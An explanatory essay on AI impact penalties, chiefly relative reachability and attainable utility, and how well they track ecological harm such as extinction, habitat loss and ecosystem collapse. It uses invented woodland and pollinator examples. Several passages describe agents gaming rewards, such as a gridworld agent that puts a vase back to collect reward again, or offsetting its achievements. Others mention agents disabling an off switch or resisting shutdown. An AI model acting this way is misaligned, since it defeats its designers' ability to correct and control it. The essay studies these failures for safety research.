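# Irreversibility and State-Reachability Penalties as Proxies for Ecological Harm by AI Agents

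## What are impact penalties, and which ecological harms are at issue?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its environment. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to prevent damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Several of the best-known versions measure damage by irreversibility, so the agent loses reward when it makes some past or possible state of the world harder or impossible to reach. Ecologists also worry about irreversible change, with extinction as the standard case. This raises the question of whether such a penalty would protect species, habitats and ecosystems from an agent that manages land or water. Almost no published work joins the two fields, so most of the answer has to come from applying the published formulas to ecological facts.

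### Agents and rewards

The penalties belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use its standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. A state is a description of the environment at one moment. At each time step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, which is simply a number. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

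$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$ per year, a reward 80 years away is worth less than 2% of the same reward today. Krakovna and colleagues also assume one special action, the noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for a step. It gives a precise meaning to "doing nothing".

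Reward functions usually describe a task and leave out the rest of the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no weight, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

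An agent can do serious harm to things it is merely indifferent to. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with $L$ attributes that people value and an agent whose reward mentions fewer than $L$ of them. A single constraint limits all the attributes together, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise an attribute in the reward, and earn more, so the state would not be final.

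Land use fits this model fairly well, since a hectare of wheat cannot also be a hectare of old woodland. If the reward counts only wheat, and every hectare can grow it, no woodland remains. The theorem depends on all the attributes competing for one budget, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad. A second theorem covers the cases where it is. Roughly, it applies when going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute can decline a long way.

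The obvious remedy, adding the woodland to the agent's reward, protects only what the designer remembers to include. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible disruption in advance, and a woodland contains many things an agent could disrupt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a different remedy, in which the agent keeps every attribute the reward omits at its starting value. Any gain in reward is then a real gain for people, but they add that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. An impact penalty is meant to approximate this remedy without requiring a list of the attributes.

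### The penalised reward

With the penalty included, Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action led to, and the baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of deviation reduces the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds the same three choices of baseline, deviation and scale in most of the proposals it reviews.

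The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for departing from this state would resist all change, including the natural evolution of its environment. This is a serious defect in a wood, where trees fall and seedlings come up every year. Most later proposals compare the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, either from the beginning or for one step. This comparison requires a model that can predict what would happen without the agent. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, treats this prediction as a separate problem from the choice of baseline and measure. For a wood, the model would have to predict how trees regrow and how animal populations rise and fall.

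How well an impact penalty captures ecological harm depends mostly on its deviation measure. Every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, as Naiff and Goel observe, so a useful measure must pick out the changes that people care about. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. They recount the case of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Reachability penalties instead judge changes by what the agent could still bring about afterwards.

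Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of the last parameter, $\beta$, with two examples. An agent gains little by breaking a vase to save a few seconds, so a moderate penalty makes it go round. An agent that has to make an omelette gains a lot from breaking eggs, so the same penalty does not stop it. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because an absolute ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however great the reward.

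The penalty scale $\beta$ has to be about right, though. If clearing a patch of woodland earns 2 units of reward and $d$ scores the clearing at 0.01, any $\beta$ below 200 still leaves the agent with a net gain from clearing. If $\beta$ is much too high, the agent does nothing useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers $\beta$ step by step may jump straight from an agent that never acts to one that acts unsafely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed scale with one that adjusts during operation, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

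However, changing $\beta$ cannot correct a bad measure $d$. If $d$ gives a harmless act a higher score than a harmful one, multiplying both scores by $\beta$ leaves them in the wrong order.

### What a proxy has to do

Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, which people care about more. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. Irreversibility is a proxy for side effects. The irreversibility that an agent computes is therefore two proxies away from ecological harm, and either proxy can fail.

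A good proxy rises when harm rises, stays low when there is no harm, and keeps doing both when an agent optimises against it. Lindner and colleagues describe a proxy that fails on all three counts. An AI system runs a chemical plant and loses reward according to the mass of waste that the plant releases. One reaction that makes the product yields a small amount of mostly toxic waste, while another yields a larger amount of harmless gas such as oxygen. The system has an incentive to choose the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. The penalty would also discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

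In *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the method, Krakovna (2018) acknowledges that reachability measures also have a gap, since people may care about some effects that do not reduce future options. This gap could be large for ecology, because an animal population that crashes and recovers may leave every later option open even though animals died.

Optimisation is the hardest of these tests because a proxy can look fine until an agent optimises for it. In a worked example by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, people value four attributes of a content feed (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), but the system's reward covers only the first two. True value at first rises with the reward, then levels off and falls while the reward keeps rising, so anyone who checked only the early data would have approved the proxy. Amodei and colleagues describe a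 different failure, in which an agent is penalised for its power to influence its environment. Such an agent could reduce its penalty by smashing a vase now, because it would then no longer have the option of breaking it later.

Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. Each gridworld has a hidden performance function, which represents what the designer actually wants and which the agent never observes. They used this function to score the agent's behaviour and to choose the best $\beta$ for each penalty from eight values between 0.1 and 300. Nobody has such a function for a forest. To judge whether a penalty works there, we have to rely on evidence about how species die out and how ecosystems recover, and we have to be careful about what we count as harm.

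### The ecological harms

Extinction has the clearest definition. *The Global Assessment Report on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services* (2021), from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity science, defines a population or species as extinct when all its individuals have died. Local extinction is the loss of one population, and global extinction is the loss of the species everywhere. The difference matters for any test of reversibility because people can sometimes restock a place from elsewhere after a local extinction, but after a global extinction no individuals remain to restock it with. The report's glossary also includes functional extinction, in which the surviving individuals are too few to play their part in the ecosystem. IPBES notes that a species goes on the Red List as Extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, so official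 records lag behind extinctions.

Habitat loss is relative to a species. The *Habitat loss* entry in a United Nations Environment Programme glossary defines it as the loss of suitable habitat such that a given species no longer occurs in the area. Felling a wood may remove habitat for woodpeckers and create it for skylarks. Martin, Galán-Acedo and colleagues (2026), in *Habitat fragmentation can either increase or decrease with habitat loss*, distinguish habitat loss from fragmentation, which is the breaking apart of habitat into separate patches.

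IPBES's *habitat degradation* entry applies the term to any process that lowers habitat quality, whether natural, such as drought, or human, such as forestry. The habitat remains in place. Because degradation comes in degrees, it is hard to capture with a measure that only distinguishes the possible from the impossible.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), in its 2024 guidelines for the Red List of Ecosystems, defines ecosystem collapse as a transformation of identity, in which an ecosystem loses its defining features and a different kind of ecosystem replaces it. The guidelines' main illustration is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, whose water level was roughly stable from 1911 to 1960. Farmers then took more and more of the inflow for irrigation. By 2005 the sea had shrunk to a fraction of its volume, its salinity had risen tenfold, and surveys recorded only 28 aquatic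 species, where there had once been 20 species of freshwater fish and more than 150 of invertebrates. IUCN places the collapse somewhere between 1976 and 1989, when most of the original life vanished. The sea still held a good deal of water then, so a measure that counted only complete drying as collapse would have registered it years too late.

### A hundred parcels of woodland

A small example makes it possible to calculate with these ideas. All its numbers are invented.

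An agent plans land use over 100 parcels of old-growth woodland. Each year it can clear parcels for crops or leave them alone, and its task reward counts only the crops. A cleared parcel takes 80 years to regain old-growth condition if the agent leaves it alone. One bird species persists only while at least 30 parcels stand.

The figure of 30 represents what ecologists call an extinction threshold, the minimum amount of habitat a population needs to persist. According to *Detecting Fragmentation Extinction Thresholds for Forest Understory Plant Species in Peninsular Spain*, theoretical models predict that a more fragmented landscape reaches this threshold after less habitat loss. In a real wood, it would therefore matter which parcels the agent cleared as well as how many. The example ignores this to keep the arithmetic simple.

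Without a penalty, the agent clears every parcel, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts. After the first clearing, 99 parcels remain, the bird survives, and the cleared parcel can be old woodland again in 80 years. The seventy-first clearing removes the same kind of trees, which would take the same 80 years to regrow, but it leaves only 29 parcels and the bird dies out. If the agent stopped there and let every parcel regrow, the woodland would eventually be complete again, but without the bird. Bringing the bird back would depend on whether it lived anywhere else.

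A penalty on irreversible change should work well at the seventy-first clearing, if its measure includes the bird. How it should treat the first seventy is less clear, because each could in principle be undone, though only over a human lifetime. Some irreversible changes also do no harm, and some do good, such as wiping out an invasive pest. All of these penalties therefore raise the question of how closely irreversibility tracks ecological harm.

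## How do reachability penalties measure irreversible change?

Krakovna and colleagues build the deviation measure $d$ from reachability, which expresses how reliably and how quickly the agent could get from one state to another if it tried. The penalties can therefore reflect extinction or regrowth only through their effects on reachability.

### Reachability and its discount

Imagine that the agent drops its task and tries only to get from state $x$ to state $y$. Under a policy $\pi$ the trip takes $N_\pi(x;y)$ steps, a number that may depend on chance. Reachability is

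$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where the reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. It is separate from the discount $\gamma$ on rewards. A state has reachability 1 from itself, because the trip takes no steps, and a state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. The values in between follow from a one-step rule:

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_{a} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y.$$

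For each action $a$, the agent averages the reachability of $y$ over the states $z$ that might come next. It then takes the highest average and multiplies it by $\gamma_r$ to discount for the step taken.

In the woodland of 100 parcels, a cleared parcel takes 80 years to become old woodland again. With no discount ($\gamma_r = 1$), the reachability of the old state is the probability of ever returning to it. If regrowth is certain, reachability is therefore 1, and clearing counts as completely reversible. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ per year, reachability is $0.99^{80}$, or about 0.45. If regrowth has only a 60% chance of success, reachability is 0.6 without the discount and about 0.27 with it.

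These calculations treat "old woodland" as one state, but no wood returns to exactly the same arrangement of trees. For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant that gives partial credit for reaching a state close to the target. A state at distance $\delta$ from the target scores $e^{-\delta}$, so a state at distance 0.1 scores 0.90 and one at distance 2 scores 0.14. The choice of distance measure determines whether a wood without its rare bird counts as close to the target or far from it.

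### One lost state or many

The simplest penalty asks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline $s'_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

For clearing one parcel, this unreachability penalty is 0.55 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and 0 at $\gamma_r = 1$. For an extinction, it is 1 at both values, which is the maximum. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the baseline unreachable, so both get a penalty of 1, and the agent has no reason to stop after the first.

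Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. It looks at every state $s$ in the whole set of states $S$ and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Each term compares how reachable $s$ would have been from the baseline with how reachable it is now. Breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable than breaking one, so its penalty is larger. The "max" counts only losses in reachability, so a newly reachable state cannot offset a lost one.

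Relative reachability compares states one by one, which matters for ecology. Some earlier work used empowerment, roughly the amount of control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could swap one object for another without changing its empowerment. By the same logic, an agent that replaced a lake's native trout with carp might have as many possible futures as before. Relative reachability would still count the loss, because the agent could no longer reach the states with trout.

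### From states to goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent never actually pursues. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under that function after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for the noop, the attainable utility penalty is

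$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

divided by a scale factor, such as the total the agent could attain by doing nothing. For a land manager the goals might be timber, clean water or the number of singing birds. Turner and colleagues didn't choose meaningful goals at all. They generated the reward functions at random, thirty by default, and found that as few as five could be enough to make the agent avoid side effects. Their explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. An agent that has wedged a crate into a corner is worse placed for almost anything involving crates.

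Because of the absolute value bars, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is about to be shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues also see a drawback, because penalizing gains makes it harder for the agent to create desirable change.

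Both penalties fit one general formula, the value-difference form:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

Here $x$ ranges over a list of things the designer wants to keep attainable, $V_x$ is how attainable $x$ is from a given state, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ either drops the gains or takes absolute values. In relative reachability, the list contains every state, each with weight $1/|S|$. In attainable utility, it contains the auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later extended attainable utility to arbitrary scoring functions. The list and the weights matter most to an ecologist because they are where a species could be included in the penalty.

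### Three baselines

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact and need not be a good outcome.

The starting state baseline works in a room where only the agent moves anything, but in a wood it gives the agent a reason to interfere with natural processes. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. Storms fell the same trees in both worlds, so they add no penalty. However, the agent is penalized for its achievements for as long as they last, so it may undo them once it has collected its reward, which is called offsetting. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which branches off from the previous state and assumes the agent skipped only its latest action, so that each action is counted once.

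The stepwise baseline misses slow effects. Suppose an agent dams a stream, and five years later the last newts in the pond below die. In the year the agent builds the dam, the newts are alive whether or not it builds it. In the fifth year, the dam is already there, so the newts die even if the agent does nothing that year. No single year's comparison shows a difference, so the agent receives no penalty for the loss of the newts.

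The remedy is an inaction rollout, a projection of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. In the year of the damming, the agent projects one future from the dammed stream and another from the free one, then compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, nine steps into the episode in their tests, and so miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the whole projection, replacing each $V_x$ in the penalty with a rollout value

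$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1. It follows that an option which vanishes for good after $k$ steps costs $\gamma^k$ times as much as one that vanishes at once. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per year, newts that die in five years cost about 77% as much as newts that die today.

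Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to prevent harm it has already been penalized for, and this problem was serious enough to change Krakovna's mind about the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. The open door then becomes the default, and closing it does not cancel the earlier penalty.

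A land-management agent might open a gate in a deer fence to bring in machinery. It receives one penalty, on opening the gate, for the seedlings that deer will eat. After that, the penalty gives it no reason to shut the gate. If the penalty uses absolute differences, shutting the gate adds a further penalty.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline and writing the task reward so that the agent keeps earning it while its good result lasts. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this works. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its result may also be large enough to outweigh the side effects of that result. Many tasks, surely including running a farm, never reach a finished state. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it would keep earning reward if left on. Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggests in *Tradeoff between desirable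 properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. But in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she said she had no good answer about which baseline is right. The stepwise version has stayed in use, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

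Assuming that the agent does nothing creates two further problems. The first, which Lindner and colleagues note, is that inaction can be disastrous when a system needs continuous control, as a car on a highway does. If an agent controls a reservoir's gates and doing nothing during a storm would flood the valley, the stepwise baseline includes the flood, so the agent can cause it without penalty. The second is that a rollout assumes the agent does nothing after its current action, so the penalty ignores any later steps it would take to limit the effects. An agent that lights a controlled burn would be penalized as if it then left the fire unattended.

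### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three gridworlds, each containing one object that matters and designed to provoke one kind of bad behaviour. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with a perfect model of the noop's effects. The results are averages over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

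The Sushi environment tests for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state baseline. States containing the sushi become unreachable once the person eats it, so the agent knocked the dish off the belt to keep them reachable. The other two baselines removed this problem because the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world.

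Unreachability with the starting state baseline passed this test only because of a quirk in the layout. Whatever the agent did, it could not return to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always 1 and did not affect its choices. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the work, says the penalty passes "arguably, for the wrong reason".

In the Vase environment, a vase rides a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability scored 0 because the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in the baseline, and reaching that state from one with an intact vase takes a few steps, so the agent received a small penalty on every turn until the vase broke. With no discount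 and only losses of reachability counted, there was no penalty, so the agent had no reason to put the vase back. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of this environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase back and took it off again to collect more reward. She fixed this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, but she later became less keen on the test.

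The Box environment tests whether a penalty takes the magnitude of an irreversible effect into account. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent using it took the short route under all three baselines. Agents using the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored close to perfect under all three.

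| Discounted penalty | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
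| Attainable utility | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Pass | Mixed | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues tested both penalties in five gridworlds of their own, including versions of the box and the vase. Attainable utility passed all five. They ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. It failed on the vase and on a test of whether the agent would let people switch it off. They attributed these failures to the baseline and the choice of $f$, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the settings they used for attainable utility.

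These results are now old, and they come from small grid worlds. The failures are more informative than the passes. If a formula fails with one box and one corner, the flaw is in the formula and will remain when it is applied to a forest. A pass shows only that the formula gave the intended answer in a case where everybody already knew it.

### The argument for keeping options open

Turner and colleagues explain why an agent should consider states that nobody has asked for. They treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct their mistakes. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal requires. Nobody knows in advance what that goal will be, but an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably be able to pursue that one too. Economists call a similar idea quasi-option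 value, the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until more information arrives.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive an auxiliary reward from the premise that side effects matter because people will later want to do other things in the same environment. On this account, a broken vase would be no loss in a room that nobody would ever use again. The agent assumes that its current task will be followed by an unknown second task, which is to reach a goal state, with every state equally likely to be the goal. The auxiliary reward is the agent's expected success on that second task.

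On its own this reward brings back the sushi problem, since a hungry person also spoils future tasks. The authors therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could have done it too. If the real agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs $n'$, then in a world without chance the credit is the smaller of $\gamma^{n}$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. The shortfall against the reference agent is

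$$\max(0,\; \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$$

which is exactly one term of relative reachability. In such a world, relative reachability is the expected loss on a random future request. They also prove that, without chance, an agent with no task to do can never gain by departing from the baseline. They have no satisfactory version for a world with chance in it, and any real ecosystem has plenty.

The new future-tasks penalty passed the earlier tests and a harder one, in which the agent collects coins behind boxes. Taking a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward whatever it did, and it jammed every box in both the two-box and three-box versions. The future-tasks agent jammed none in the two-box version. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using an approximation jammed about one box per episode.

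The argument gives a good reason to keep a species that nobody currently values, but two of its assumptions look weak when the options concern wildlife.

The first assumption is that the agent's options can represent everyone's. Naiff and Goel call these measures indexical because they score the world by what the agent could bring about. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never show up in the agent's calculations. Those calculations could also omit a river mouth far downstream of a farm.

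The other is the uniform draw, which makes a request for a lifeless meadow as likely as a request for any particular mix of living species. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of tasks from human feedback instead. Krakovna went further in the AXRP interview, saying that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about what people want.

### Three species in a meadow

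The effect of counting all states equally is easiest to see in a small example. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, each either intact or broken. This report applies their formula to three species below, and the result should worry an ecologist.

Suppose a meadow has three pollinators: a bumblebee, a hoverfly and a moth. Each is present or absent, so there are eight possible states. The agent can wipe out any of the pollinators but can't bring them back. Nothing else changes, and there is no discount, so reachability is always 1 or 0.

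From the intact meadow, the agent can reach all eight states. After the bumblebee is lost, it can reach only the four states without bumblebees, so the penalty is 4/8, or 1/2. Losing the hoverfly next reduces the reachable states from four to two, for a penalty of 2/8, or 1/4. Losing the moth, the last pollinator, reduces them from two to one and has the smallest penalty, 1/8, even though it ends pollination.

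This happens because relative reachability counts combinations of species. Each living species doubles the number of combinations available, so each extinction halves it. When only the moth is left, its extinction removes only the state "moth alone". In terms of future tasks, half of all possible requests involve a bumblebee, and most of the requests that involve a moth became impossible when the other two species died out.

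With any number of species, the first extinction adds 1/2 to the penalty, the tenth adds about 1/1,000, and all the extinctions after the first add less than 1/2 combined. An agent can therefore gain from causing several extinctions even when causing only one would be a net loss. Suppose that the penalty is multiplied by $\beta = 10$ and that each extinction earns the agent 3 units of task reward. One extinction earns 3 and incurs a penalty of 5, so the agent would refuse it. Three extinctions earn 9 and incur a penalty of 8.75, so an agent that plans ahead would cause all three, leaving aside the discount on later rewards.

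The penalty also depends on what else the agent could destroy. If it had no means of killing the hoverfly or the moth, only two states would be reachable from the intact meadow, and the penalty for wiping out the bumblebee would be 1/8 instead of 1/2, even though the bumblebee would be extinct in both cases.

A reachability discount shrinks the differences between the three penalties but doesn't eliminate them. The penalties become $(1+\gamma_r)^2/8$, $(1+\gamma_r)/8$ and $1/8$. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the value used in the 2018 experiments, the first is still almost four times the last.

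Krakovna and colleagues mention weights as a possible refinement, since people value some states much more than others. Each state $s$ would get its own weight $w_s$ in place of $1/|S|$. Putting most of the weight on the intact meadow would make the penalties for the three extinctions more unequal. If that state has all the weight, the first extinction adds a penalty of 1 and the other two add nothing. To make the three penalties equal, the designer has to give a weight of 1/3 to each state in which a single species survives alone, and zero to the rest. This works because "moth alone" stays reachable for exactly as long as the moth is alive, but the weights then don't reflect how much people value each state, since nobody wants a meadow with only moths in it.

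Unless some weights are negative, the penalty for losing a species can't be higher when it is the last one left than when other species are still alive. For example, a moth's extinction makes every state containing the moth unreachable. While other species are alive, those states include "moth alone" and several more. Once the others are extinct, only "moth alone" remains to be lost, so the sum of the lost states' weights can't be larger than before.

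The value-difference form can avoid this problem because its list can include goals that many different states would satisfy. For example, the list could be "bumblebee alive", "hoverfly alive", "moth alive" and "at least one pollinator alive", with a weight of 1/4 each. The first two extinctions would then each add 1/4 to the penalty, and the last would add 1/2 because it makes two goals unreachable.

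| Penalty added, no discount | First extinction | Second | Third | All three in one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachability, stepwise baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Relative reachability, all weight on the intact meadow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four goals, equal weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

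Plain unreachability with the stepwise baseline assigns the same penalty, 1, for killing each of the three species separately. But it also assigns a penalty of 1 for killing all three with a single action, so an agent that intends to clear the meadow can reduce its total penalty by two thirds by killing them all at once.

The four-goal version gives the most sensible penalties because someone knew that these three insects perform the same ecological function. Impact penalties were supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. In the comments on her 2020 post, Krakovna accepts that some structure of this kind is probably unavoidable. She thinks agents might learn it without explicit human input, by observing how people have arranged the world, and could then give extra weight to states in which pigeons or cats, for example, are alive. It is doubtful that this would help hoverflies, since few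 people have arranged anything for their benefit.

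## When does ecological damage count as irreversible?

In the woodland example, clearing a parcel reduces reachability by 0.55 with a discount factor of 0.99 a year, and by zero without discounting. To judge which figure is more accurate, we need to know what ecologists mean by "irreversible", but most of them don't define the term.

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how natural scientists use these terms. They screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which the terms mattered to the research, for instance as the criterion a study tested. Of these, 74.7% gave no definition. Another 319 used the terms only in passing, often as a warning. Climate scientists usually gave a timescale for irreversibility, while ecologists tended to be vague about time.

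Buhr and colleagues distinguish categorical from relative irreversibility. A change is categorically irreversible if it can never be reversed, as with extinction (leaving aside proposals for de-extinction). It is relatively irreversible if it can't be reversed within a period that people care about, though it might reverse over a longer one. Undiscounted reachability matches the categorical sense because it counts any return in full, however late. Discounting gives later returns less weight, so it captures the relative sense as a matter of degree.

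The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has defined the relative sense in two ways. Its fifth assessment compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the disturbed state. The current definition, in *AR6 SYR Annex I*, compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest". If an agent clears a parcel in one year and the parcel takes 80 years to regrow, the older comparison, taken literally, makes the clearing irreversible, since 80 years is much longer than one. Under the newer definition, the clearing is irreversible for a farmer with a ten-year lease but reversible for somebody planning over a thousand years.

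Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. Reachability assumes the best available policy, so it also counts any restoration the agent could carry out. An agent that overestimates how well its tree-planting would work would therefore classify less damage as irreversible than the IPCC would.

Reachability also leaves out the cost of restoration. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their discounted measure accounts for the time a return takes but not for the reward the agent would give up along the way. If an agent could restore a marsh in one year by spending everything it has, the marsh would still count as 0.99 reachable. Land managers often use "irreversible" differently. Buhr and colleagues cite work in which calling damage irreversible amounts to deciding that it is too costly to undo. Similarly, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Two Conceptions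 of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, only a continuum of cost.

### The same wood, or one like it

Sunstein also observes that any act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough. A government can tear up a highway it built in May, but it can't go back and use the land for something else that May. This problem is acute for ecosystems because no woodland returns to exactly its old state. Whether the agent can "reach" the old woodland therefore depends on which differences the agent ignores, which we can call the grain of the description.

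In the standard illustration, from *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick in a bucketful of water with a slightly different balance of salts. If people care only about the quantity of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact salts, perhaps because the water is a carefully balanced industrial solution, undoing it is very hard. If they care about the particular molecules, perhaps because the water came from the last bath of somebody's dead husband, undoing it is impossible. Armstrong concludes that no measure of irreversibility can work without some information about human preferences.

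One reply is that the robot should play safe and walk around the bucket. Turner argued roughly this in the comments, saying that kicking the bucket would disturb the agent's ability to pursue most goals and that attainable utility doesn't depend on literal reversibility. Armstrong answered that an agent can't act at all if it avoids every act that could do irreparable harm by the standards of some possible goal, so it sometimes has to kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when.

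Two other commenters tried to do without those preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that for most goals the particular atoms don't matter, so the penalty would roughly match the effort of making an equivalent bucketful of salt water. That seems reasonable for salt water but is less reassuring for a wood, because a spruce plantation would serve many goals about timber or shade as well as an ancient oakwood does, and it is much easier to produce. Donald Hobson proposed judging a reversal by the features that help to predict the future, so the state of a nuclear reactor would matter far more than the eddies in a pool. A pollinator would count, because its presence affects which plants set seed next year. A rare orchid on which nothing else depends would hardly count, although conservationists might care about it more than anything else in the wood.

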